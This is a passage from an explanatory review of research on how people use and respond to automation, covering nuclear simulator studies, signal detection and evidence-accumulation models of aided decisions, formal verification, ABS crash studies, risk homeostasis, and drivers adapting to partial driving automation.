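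Jamieson and Skraaning also had data from nuclear power simulators, mostly at Halden. They reanalysed four older studies, which *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes as stages in disillusionment. In a 2009 study, automation took a whole plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power while operators stood by to help when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, and found 17 probable cases and 127 that raised no such concern. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. The study shows that professionals can cope with a lot of automation, but because it did not vary the degree of automation, it can't show whether they would have coped equally well with less.

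Another study, from 2002, tested a computer system that guided people through plant procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. This supports the part of the lumberjack effect that says more automation improves routine performance, but not the part that says it worsens performance after a failure. The participants worked alone, and the presentation describes them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to real crews.

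The study that caused the most argument was Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator tested a plant's pressure-relief system, using procedures that were either manual or automated to one of three degrees. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no effect on workload or on performance when something failed. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

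Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. Their most important objection was that the automation never failed. The "failure" was a valve in the plant that didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. A better procedure system might help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so there is no reason to expect more automation to make things worse.

The line between a fault in the plant and a fault in the automation isn't always clear. MCAS, for example, worked as programmed but made a sensor fault much worse. But if the procedure system never gave the crews a wrong instruction, Wickens and colleagues are right that the valve problem is weak evidence of how crews would respond to automation that fails.

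They also doubted the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The crews also answered after each scenario had ended, when they might have already worked out what had gone wrong. So the finding that awareness increased is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

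The study was also small. With eight crews, a comparison between two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. Much smaller effects could matter in a real plant. Every crew also dealt with a stuck valve in each of the four conditions. By the second or third time they were presumably expecting trouble, which would hide any difficulty specific to a first failure.

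Wickens and colleagues added that the study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't have shown a trade-off between routine and failure performance. But the 2018 papers list a result of zero for routine performance in what appears to be the same experiment.

The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more trouble with being out of the loop when the procedures were more automated. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. However, if trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do, ratings of being out of the loop may be too. The operators may have noticed a real risk that a study of eight crews was too small to reveal, or they may have disliked the system but coped well with it.

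Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work in their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Wickens and colleagues agreed that the meta-analysis had lacked real operators in realistic settings, and said that the question was still open. Both sides are probably right about the other's evidence, since the meta-analysis doesn't show that the trade-off occurs among professionals and the nuclear study doesn't rule it out.

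### Do students explain the difference?

The experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that students show the trade-off and professionals do not. The nuclear operators worked in teams on a familiar kind of plant, with detailed procedures. The students usually worked alone on a task they had learned that day, often while doing other tasks. The two groups also faced different kinds of failure, and the experiments measured awareness differently. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

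Expertise alone doesn't seem to protect people. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often describe the same problems. But accident reports can't show that more automation makes failures worse, because they leave out the flights on which pilots recovered without difficulty.

Wickens describes a more useful experiment, in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Participants solved fewer conflicts when the aid first failed than when it was right, so their experience did not prevent a drop in performance. But Wickens acknowledges that the experiment did not include a failure of less advanced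 automation, so it can't show whether performance would have dropped less with an aid that only warned of the conflict.

Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, and the first failure harmed their performance much less. The aid did just as much of the task for both groups, so its degree of automation can't explain the difference. The display let controllers see the information behind the advice, which designers call transparency. In the other set of slides, Wickens counts 15 studies of transparency. Twelve found that it reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that it increased the harm. So an engineer who knows only a system's degree of automation will miss a strong influence on how people cope when it fails.

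The degree of automation can be hard to determine in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning revisited a 1998 nuclear simulator experiment in which three experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the classification from simulator records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula, but none matched the experts' judgement. Similarly, several airlines defined fixed levels of cockpit automation for their pilots, but gave them up because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale.

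Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the rule may give useful predictions for simple work. An example would be following a guidance line on a screen, where the designer can say exactly what the automation does and what a failure looks like. To test whether the rule also holds in a control room, researchers would need to make the procedure system itself give wrong instructions, at two or more degrees of automation, to crews who had never seen it fail. They would also need many more than eight crews.

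## How accurate are mathematical models of a person using an automated aid?

Rules about trust, reliability and the degree of automation mostly predict the direction of an effect. Mathematical models of people using automated aids predict quantities, such as the share of faults that an operator with an alarm will miss. Some also calculate how well an ideal operator would do with the same alarm, which engineers can use as a standard for judging real operators' use of it.

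### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory describes how someone decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain. For example, an operator listening for worn bearings in pumps will hear some rattling in healthy pumps and very little in some faulty ones. The theory represents the strength of the evidence with two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for healthy pumps and one for faulty ones.

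Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the peaks of the two curves. Someone with a d′ of 0 can only guess, and someone with a d′ of 5 is almost always right. The decision threshold is the strength of evidence above which the operator reports a fault. Lowering it catches more faults but produces more false alarms, without changing d′.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of faulty pumps that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of healthy pumps that the operator wrongly reports:

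d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The second formula gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves. An operator who reports a fault in 77 per cent of faulty pumps and 23 per cent of healthy ones has a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.

### How far an alarm should move the threshold

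Suppose that 10 per cent of pumps are faulty, and that an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of faulty pumps and 10 per cent of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 pumps, 100 are faulty and 900 are healthy, so the odds against a fault are initially 9 to 1. The alarm sounds for 90 faulty pumps and 90 healthy ones, so the odds are even when it sounds. It stays silent for 10 faulty pumps and 810 healthy ones, so the odds against a fault are 81 to 1 when it is silent.

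If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, an ideal operator reports a fault only when the evidence outweighs these odds. This puts the ideal threshold at

ln(odds against a fault) / d′

For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Situation | Odds against a fault | Ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm installed | 9 to 1 | 1.46 |
| Alarm sounds | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Alarm is silent | 81 to 1 | 2.93 |

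The drop in the threshold when the alarm sounds measures compliance, and the rise when it is silent measures reliance. If a miss did nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator would divide all three odds by nine, and every threshold would fall.

Without the alarm, this operator would miss 76 per cent of the faults, because faults are so rare that the evidence is usually too weak to justify reporting one. Ideal use of the alarm cuts this to 30 per cent. Total errors, counting misses and false alarms together, fall from 8.8 to 5.1 per cent of pumps, while the alarm alone would be wrong about 10 per cent of them. (This assumes that the alarm and the operator make independent errors.)

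People tend to move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) estimated that the ideal thresholds for their participants were 1.19 below the midpoint when the aid's answer was yes and 1.19 above it when the answer was no. The participants' actual thresholds were 0.54 below and 0.60 above, about half the ideal distance. Earlier experiments found the same pattern.

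If the pump operator also moved the threshold only half as far as the ideal, 54 per cent of the faults would go unreported, instead of 30 per cent. The operator would also raise fewer false alarms, so total errors would rise only from 5.1 to 6.1 per cent of pumps. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice the extra unreported faults.

### The ideal combination of two judgements

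An aid that reports how strong its evidence is, instead of only yes or no, gives the operator more to work with. The ideal operator then takes a weighted average of the two sets of evidence, giving more weight to whichever source is more sensitive. The sensitivity of the team is

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 can therefore reach a combined d′ of √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5. If faults and non-faults are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the person alone is right about 77 per cent of the time and the aid alone 84 per cent, while the two together can be right 89 per cent of the time. If the aid gives only a yes-or-no output, their best possible combined accuracy is about 87 per cent.

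The formula also assumes bell curves of equal width and, more importantly, independent errors. If fog obscures the view of both a camera and a driver, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between the person's random errors and the aid's is 0.5 in the example above, the team's d′ drops to about 2.1 and its accuracy to 85 per cent, barely better than the aid alone. A designer who measures the person and the aid separately and then assumes independence may promise a benefit that even an ideal operator couldn't achieve.

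### How well people actually use an aid

Bartlett and McCarley asked people to decide whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The colours were split 52 to 48, which made the task hard. After practising both ways, participants made 100 decisions with an aid and 100 without, and found out after every decision whether they had been right. The aid gave its answer before the image appeared. It had a d′ of 3 and was right 93 per cent of the time, and participants knew this.

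Across three experiments, participants answered correctly about 84 or 85 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. An ideal combination of the aid's judgments with those of a person whose sensitivity (d′) was 2, roughly the participants' average, would have been correct about 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers compared these results with seven models that predict the team's sensitivity from the sensitivity of the person and the aid. Combining all three experiments gives the following errors:

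| Model of what the person does | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weighs both sets of evidence ideally | +1.00 |
| Gives both sets of evidence equal weight | +0.92 |
| Moves the threshold ideally after a yes or no | +0.69 |
| Says "orange" if either the person or the aid thinks so | +0.46 |
| Always follows whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Follows the aid on a random 93 per cent of trials | +0.11 |
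| Tosses a coin when the two disagree | −0.27 |

Probability matching, in which people follow the aid as often as it is right, gave the most accurate prediction. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had found similar behaviour in people responding to alarms. The rule has no adjustable numbers. With seven models to choose from, one might come close by luck, but probability matching also came closest in the second and third experiments, which provided a modest out-of-sample test because they used new participants. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it as a rough guide to how well people will perform with an aid.

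However, probability matching was wrong about how people reached their decisions, because it implied that they would agree with the aid much more often than they did. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. One is that people move their thresholds too little, so they override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. The other is that people who disagree with the aid follow it at random, each at their own rate, and that these rates are spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought the first was more plausible because it implies a pattern that most people share.

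The difference matters for safety. People whose thresholds move too little will reject wrong advice more often when a problem is easy to see, but people who override the aid at random will be just as likely to accept wrong advice about an obvious problem as about a subtle one.

These participants relied on the aid too little, whereas Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions they received. The two findings are compatible because Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and so never had a good reason to follow a wrong instruction. In the dot task, both the person and the aid could be wrong. A participant with a d′ of 2 and the ideal thresholds would have followed the aid's wrong advice about 58 per cent of the time, because overriding it more often would have meant rejecting too much correct advice. To show over-reliance, a researcher therefore has to compare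 how often people follow wrong advice with how often they should have followed it.

The aid did not improve people's performance more when it gave them more information. In two of the three experiments, the aid added a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". The aid raised participants' average d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments and by 0.55 in the one without the numbers, so participants apparently ignored the numbers. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment made little difference. Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing how the aid presented its information also made little difference.

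Other studies have found that people use aids about as inefficiently in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports one replication. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people judged whether faces matched, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient models. Agreement across such different tasks makes it more likely that designers can use these benchmarks elsewhere, at least when people must make a yes-or-no judgement from uncertain evidence.

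People fall further short of ideal use as an aid becomes more reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, compared aids that were 60, 85 and 96 per cent reliable. The two more reliable aids improved performance more, but people came closest to ideal use with the least reliable one. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) describes the same result.

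Higher efficiency with a bad aid doesn't mean that people understand it better, because someone who ignored every aid would also appear more efficient with the bad ones. A person with an unaided d′ of 2 could reach a d′ of only 2.06 by making ideal use of a 60 per cent reliable aid, so ignoring it gives 97 per cent of the ideal. With a 96 per cent reliable aid, the ideal is about 4.0, and ignoring the aid gives only half of it.

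### How advice changes a decision over time

Signal detection theory leaves out how long a decision takes, as *A sequential sampling account of response bias and speed-accuracy tradeoffs* (2014) points out. An operator who makes the right decision too late may not prevent an accident. Evidence-accumulation models predict both the choice and how long it takes.

In one common version, evidence for each possible answer builds up separately until one total reaches a threshold and determines the decision. Suppose an air traffic controller has to judge whether two aircraft will come too close. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 50 units per second and evidence for "no conflict" at 30, and the threshold for both is 100. After 2 seconds, the controller decides there is a conflict, because the "no conflict" total would take 3.3 seconds to reach 100. The rates vary randomly between decisions, so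 the wrong answer sometimes reaches the threshold first. Lower thresholds produce faster decisions but more of these errors.

An aid could affect this process by speeding up evidence for the answer it recommends, lowering the threshold for that answer, or slowing down evidence for the opposite answer. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues concluded that it slows down evidence for the opposite answer in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021). They had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft were in conflict, with or without an aid that was 90 per cent reliable. Their model closely fitted the participants' performance.

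Suppose the aid in the example above wrongly advises "no conflict". If the advice slows the evidence for "conflict" from 50 to 35 units per second, the controller still gives the right answer, but after 2.9 seconds instead of 2. If it slows the evidence to 25, the evidence for "no conflict" finishes first and the controller gives the wrong answer. This fits the finding that wrong advice made participants slower and less accurate. Correct advice only slows the evidence for the wrong answer, so it can improve accuracy without making the right answer much faster.

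On this account, advice alone can't complete a decision, because the controller still has to gather some evidence from the display before either total reaches the threshold. If advice instead added evidence directly for the recommended answer, very strong advice could trigger a response before the controller had looked at the aircraft. *Automated decision aids*, a study with a similar conflict-detection task, used this kind of model to measure how much an aid influenced people's use of the display and how much it triggered responses directly. An aid that was 75 per cent reliable affected choices and response times less than one that was 95 per cent reliable. When people gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did on matched decisions without an aid, as we would expect from the example with 35 units per second.

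Strickland and colleagues fitted their model to 57,600 decisions. A close fit to both choices and response times is a harder test than a fit to average accuracy, but they chose the model's parameters to match those data, so the fit doesn't show how well the model would predict a new situation. Researchers could test this by estimating the rates for 75 and 95 per cent reliable aids, then predicting how people would use an 85 per cent reliable one before collecting any data on it. The model also makes the riskier prediction that people who receive advice but see no aircraft on the display will take much longer to answer or not answer at all.

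The model is also limited because the race between the two answers starts only when the controller considers a pair of aircraft. Many of the failures in earlier experiments happened because people were busy with another task and didn't look. A model of how people weigh advice can't predict those failures without a second model of when they pay attention.

### Simulating the whole task

Cognitive architectures can include attention, because they simulate how a person looks, remembers, chooses and acts while doing several things at once. They start from a theory of how the mind works, unlike AI models trained on records of human choices. In *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, Gluck and Pew (2005) explain that this theory limits how a modeller can represent a task.

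Some parts of the theory are quite precise. Fitts' law, which Wang and Pinto call the most common way to quantify human movement, predicts how long it takes to point at a target of width *W* at a distance *D*:

time = *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/*W*)

Doubling the distance therefore adds the same time as halving the width. An architecture can combine a formula like this with estimates of how long it takes to read a label or recall a fact. The modeller then adds rules for the task, such as "if an aircraft is near the boundary, hand it to the next controller". When ten aircraft approach the boundary together, the simulated controller can run out of time and miss one, even though the modeller wrote no rule for missing aircraft. The modeller must still decide which rules the controller knows and which come first, just as analysts in human reliability analysis must decide how to describe a task.

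The Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project, sponsored mainly by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared these architectures directly. Four teams built models to do the same simplified air traffic control tasks, and the organisers compared the models with people doing those tasks. The first experiment tested how well the models handled several tasks at once. The modellers already had the human data when they built their models, so the results measure fit to known data rather than prediction.

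*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models could approximate the trends and averages in the data. All four gave the simulated controller some form of body, such as eyes or hands, but they handled multiple tasks in different ways, so their shared success couldn't show which account of multitasking was correct.

The second experiment added learning and a proper test of prediction. Gluck and Pew's *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* describes how 90 people learned when to accept pilots' requests to change altitude. The right answer depended on fuel, aircraft size and turbulence, each of which had two possible values. For some participants only one of these mattered, others had a rule with exceptions, and the rest had no rule and had to memorise the answers. Each participant also had 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to hand to other controllers in each ten-minute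 session. This gave nine conditions with ten people in each.

The modellers received the learning data while developing their models, so the organisers expected a fairly good fit. But the organisers withheld the data from a final transfer test, which would show whether the models could generalise. Their outline of the experiment, written to introduce a conference session, describes this test but doesn't give its results. The approximate match in the first experiment therefore shows only that the models fit the data, and is little evidence of how accurately they would predict behaviour in a new task.

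Even a blind test like this has limited precision with ten people per condition. If individual error rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for a condition is uncertain by about plus or minus 9 points, so two models whose predictions differ by 5 points could both appear correct. AMBR also focused on multitasking and learning, not on how people respond when automation fails.

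The connectionist model of complacency is closer to that problem, but it too has mainly reproduced known effects. A test of prediction would use the model to set how often control returns to the operator in an unfamiliar task, then check whether that schedule reduced missed failures by the predicted amount.

### What formal verification can prove

Engineers who use formal verification list the actions an operator might take and try to prove that none of them leads to an accident, rather than predicting which one the operator will take. Wang and Pinto explain that this approach is appealing when field testing is impractical, as with autonomous cars, which might need billions of miles of driving to demonstrate their safety. They also note that the human is much harder to model than the machine, which engineers design themselves.

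Suppose a tank will overflow ten minutes after a high-level alarm unless someone closes a valve. An engineer can represent the operator as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In this example, the operator either closes the valve immediately or first finishes another task (up to four minutes), inspects the tank (up to three minutes), or does both. A program called a model checker works through every sequence the rules allow. The slowest takes seven minutes, so the checker proves that the tank never overflows if the operator follows one of these sequences.

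A simulation tests only the sequences that someone runs. If an operator can do any of three things at each of ten points, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and the dangerous one may be easy to miss. A model checker covers all of them. Formal models can also represent what the operator believes separately from what is true, so an engineer can look for sequences in which a pilot thinks the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another.

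The proof contains no probabilities, and it doesn't show that operators will keep to the list. If the engineer adds "silences the alarm and forgets about it" to the model of the tank operator, the checker will find a sequence that ends in an overflow.

A failed proof can be more useful than a successful one because it shows which human behaviour the design depends on. The engineer could then add a second valve that closes automatically after nine minutes. If that valve works and nobody can disable it, the checker can prove that the tank won't overflow, whatever the operator does. If operators can disable it, the engineer again has to predict whether they will.

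## Why do the predictions fail, and can better models fix them?

Many predictions of how people respond to automation get the direction right and the size wrong. Three explanations are common, and people often confuse them. The mildest is that current models are poor. A stronger one is that nobody can estimate certain quantities until a system is in use. The strongest is that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

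An engineer should respond differently to each explanation. If the models are poor, it makes sense to pay for better ones. If the evidence doesn't exist until people use the system, no model can replace it, so the engineer has to introduce the system gradually and measure what happens. If behaviour is unpredictable in principle, the only safe design is one that works whatever people do. The reasons predictions fail help show which explanation is right. There are five main ones: system failures are rare, models leave out context, people vary, people change their behaviour in response to the system, and the work being predicted may not exist yet.

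### Rare failures

Suppose an engineer wants to show that drivers will miss a request to take over the steering less than once in 10,000 times. She tests *n* drivers and none of them misses it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small rates, it is about

*p* = 3 / *n*

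because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is why ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 successes in a row. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if one driver fails. At the pace of the Halden simulator, 30,000 runs would take nearly 2,000 years.

The trials also have to be independent. The engineer could test 300 drivers 100 times each, but a driver who responds well once will probably do so again. If the correlation between one driver's trials is only 0.05, the standard correction divides the 30,000 trials by 1 + 99 × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 5,000 independent trials. To measure how people respond to a first failure, she needs 30,000 different drivers.

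Analysts can try to avoid this by splitting a rare event into more common steps. If drivers look away at the wrong moment 1 time in 100, and miss the warning sound 1 time in 100, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, and 300 trials are enough to check each step roughly. But multiplying the rates works only if the two errors are unrelated. If tiredness makes both more likely, so that 30 per cent of drivers who look away also miss the sound, the true rate is about 1 in 330. Measuring the connection requires many drivers who have already made the first error, and finding each one takes about 100 trials.

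Once a system is in use, trials can accumulate quickly. The US radar data on collision avoidance covered 80,955 encounters, enough to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. Because failures are rare, some rates probably can't be known in advance, but this doesn't make behaviour unpredictable in principle.

### Missing context

Some predictions fail because they leave out context that an analyst could have included. Adding five features of an encounter to one model, for example, considerably improved its predictions of pilots' compliance. Context can also matter a great deal with anti-lock brakes (ABS), which keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. They performed well on test tracks, and an analysis of past German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent.

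The effect of ABS on real roads depended on the road surface and the type of crash. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models that had no ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while those without had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was 26 per cent lower with ABS. Other 1992 cars also had a lower ratio than 1991 cars, by about 10 per cent, and correcting for this left a reduction of 18 per cent. Across five states the reduction was 10 per cent, with a standard error of 3. A lower ratio could mean that ABS prevented crashes on wet roads or that it caused some on dry ones.

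Evans also looked at two-car collisions on wet roads. Cars with ABS were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car in front, but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. A likely reason is that a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to stop, especially if that driver doesn't have ABS. If so, the increase should shrink as more cars get ABS, and the benefit to one driver depends on what other people drive, which a track test of a single car doesn't measure.

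More data can fix this kind of failure if analysts know which conditions to record, but the amount they need grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so seeing each combination 100 times takes at least 102,400 observations. Far fewer are enough if analysts assume that each condition has the same effect whatever the others are, but this assumption fails when a combination matters, as several simultaneous alerts did for the pilots of the 737 MAX. The assumption also doesn't help with conditions that nobody has thought of.

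### Variation between people and within one person

Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners. About 21,000 replied, and they reported 1,684 accidents in a year. After allowing for differences in mileage, driving experience and other factors, Broughton and Baughan estimated how ABS affected the number of accidents:

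| Drivers | Change in accidents with ABS | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men up to 55 | 16% fewer | 28% fewer to 1% fewer |
| Older men | 10% more | 11% fewer to 36% more |
| Women | 18% more | 1% fewer to 40% more |
| Everyone | 3% fewer | 12% fewer to 7% more |

The near-zero overall estimate for ABS may combine a benefit for some drivers with harm to others. The intervals are wide, but the gap between younger men and women is larger than chance would usually produce. Differences in what drivers knew about ABS may explain part of this gap. Drivers with ABS reported fewer accidents the more they knew about it, and younger men knew the most. But older men who knew a lot about ABS still reported more accidents than older men without ABS, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

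Differences between people are mostly a practical problem. A larger survey could measure them much more precisely, and a model that includes them would make better predictions for a new group of drivers. Even 100 records of one person's braking would help predict how that person brakes.

Variation within one person is harder to remove. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to choose between gambles and repeated the questions on another day. About a quarter of the answers changed. Suppose someone picks one of the two gambles with probability *q* each time. The chance of two different answers is then 2*q*(1 − *q*), which equals 0.25 when *q* is about 0.85. Even the best model based only on the person and the gambles would therefore predict only about 85 per cent of such choices correctly.

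That ceiling applies only to predictions made from this information. If people changed their answers because they were tired the second time, a model that included tiredness could do better. An engineer won't know how tired each future driver will be, but she can still estimate how often drivers as a group will make a particular choice.

### Behavioural adaptation

The ABS prediction also assumed that people would drive the same way after they got better brakes. Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act caused by the introduction of a system. As early as 1938, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes don't in themselves make driving safer, because drivers learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin.

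A small increase in speed can be enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose that a driver on a wet road reacts in one second, and that ABS raises the braking force so that the car slows by 6 metres per second each second instead of 5. At 72 km/h, the total stopping distance falls from 60 metres to about 53. If the driver speeds up to 77 km/h, it is 60 metres again. (The braking figures are invented.)

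In *Improved Safety Through Improved Technical Measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested whether drivers cancel the safety benefit of ABS. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with and without ABS, and collected data on accidents from 1981 to 1983 and on driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment matters because cautious people might otherwise be more likely to choose cars with safety features.

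The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Vrolix (2006) reports in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that drivers with ABS braked very hard more often, took sharper turns, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to act fast to avoid a collision. Vrolix also says they drove faster, but according to the psychologist Gerald Wilde, they did so at only one of four measuring points.

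Wilde sees the study as support for his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people are willing to accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. If so, safer brakes will have no lasting effect on accidents unless people also become less willing to take risks. Evans thinks ABS reduced the total harm in Munich even though the number of crashes stayed the same, because the crashes it seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. However, Vrolix reports that a further year of accidents at the same company showed no difference in severity, and that the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads.

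The dispute is easier to follow with a formula. If engineers predict that a measure will cut accidents by *E*, and drivers cancel a share *c* of the benefit, the actual reduction is

*A* = (1 − *c*) × *E*

If the predicted reduction in accidents is 12 per cent, drivers who cancel half of the benefit still have 6 per cent fewer accidents, and those who cancel one and a half times the benefit have 6 per cent more. Wilde's theory implies that *c*, the share of the benefit that drivers cancel, is close to 1 in the long run. The economist Sam Peltzman also argued that drivers trade some of their extra safety for speed or convenience, but his theory doesn't imply a particular value of *c*.

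Other evidence makes a universal value of 1 unlikely. Measurements of 273,780 vehicles showed that drivers sped up after a Norwegian road got street lights, and drivers also reported being less alert. Yet a review of many lighting schemes, cited by Vrolix, found an average drop of 64 per cent in fatal accidents after dark and 28 per cent in accidents with injuries. Schleinitz (2018) recorded ordinary cycling trips and found no significant link between wearing a helmet and speed after accounting for trip length, type of bicycle, age and gender. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams flatly reject Wilde's claim that road-safety research has validated his theory.

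The theory is also hard to test, because Wilde doesn't say how to measure the level of risk people accept. The result of a test also depends on which accident rate he means. Wilde (1988), in *Risk homeostasis theory and traffic accidents*, accepts that new technology has greatly reduced accident losses per mile, but argues that losses per hour on the road and per head of population haven't fallen as much. People who drive further because roads are safer could produce this pattern without driving any less carefully.

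The amount of adaptation probably also differs between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* compared police records with data on three safety systems in Israeli cars. The systems were associated with more speeding tickets, but only among cars that also had parking tickets. This might mean rule-breakers adapt more. But nobody assigned the cars at random, so people who like to drive fast may have bought cars with more safety equipment.

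### Months with partial driving automation

Drivers can also adapt to partial driving automation by paying less attention. These systems steer within a lane and keep a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have followed drivers as they got used to the systems.

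A test on the first day would have missed nearly all of the change in drivers' behaviour that IIHS reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Volunteers who had just received a car were about as attentive with the automation as without it. After a month, the ten drivers with Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to seem disengaged as at the start, and 17 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely. These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after finding errors in its video coding.

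IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 29 people each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They were split into three groups, which differed in their software version or in how they were recruited. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, than without it. The first two groups did this more in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the start.

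In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it sensed no turning, it showed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings, and eventually stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

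Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how to stop the warnings quickly. Around the time of the reminders, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often, so the fall in stronger warnings did not mean that they had become more attentive. A model that kept the rate of stronger warnings at its first-week level would have predicted nearly three times as many in the fourth week as there were.

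Individual drivers also differed greatly. Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, and one driver was responsible for 12 of them. With only 14 people in the study, the predicted number of lockouts would depend heavily on whether the sample included a driver like that.

It is much less clear how these changes affect crashes. The Tesla study's 12,000 miles were too few to measure a crash rate, since the US average of about two police-reported crashes per million miles would produce only about 0.02 crashes over that distance. Insurance data cover many more cars, but in 2020 IIHS said that neither insurance claims nor field tests showed that adding lane-centring brought safety benefits like those of adaptive cruise control, which only controls speed and distance. In 2024 it again found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, this time in Nissan and BMW cars. US manufacturers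 have had to report certain crashes involving these systems since 2021, but crash rates can't be calculated from those reports without the miles driven.

The lack of a clear benefit doesn't prove that inattention cancelled one out. The systems may prevent few crashes even when drivers pay attention, or drivers may look away mainly when the road is easy. Earlier simulator studies of adaptive cruise control also left its overall effect on safety unclear. Vrolix describes one in which drivers using it reacted too late and hit a stationary queue more often, and another in which 4 out of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. These results correctly suggested that drivers would be slow to take over, but IIHS later thought that adaptive cruise control might improve safety overall. The studies tested drivers in dangerous situations but didn't measure how often those situations occur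 on real roads.

### The Lucas critique

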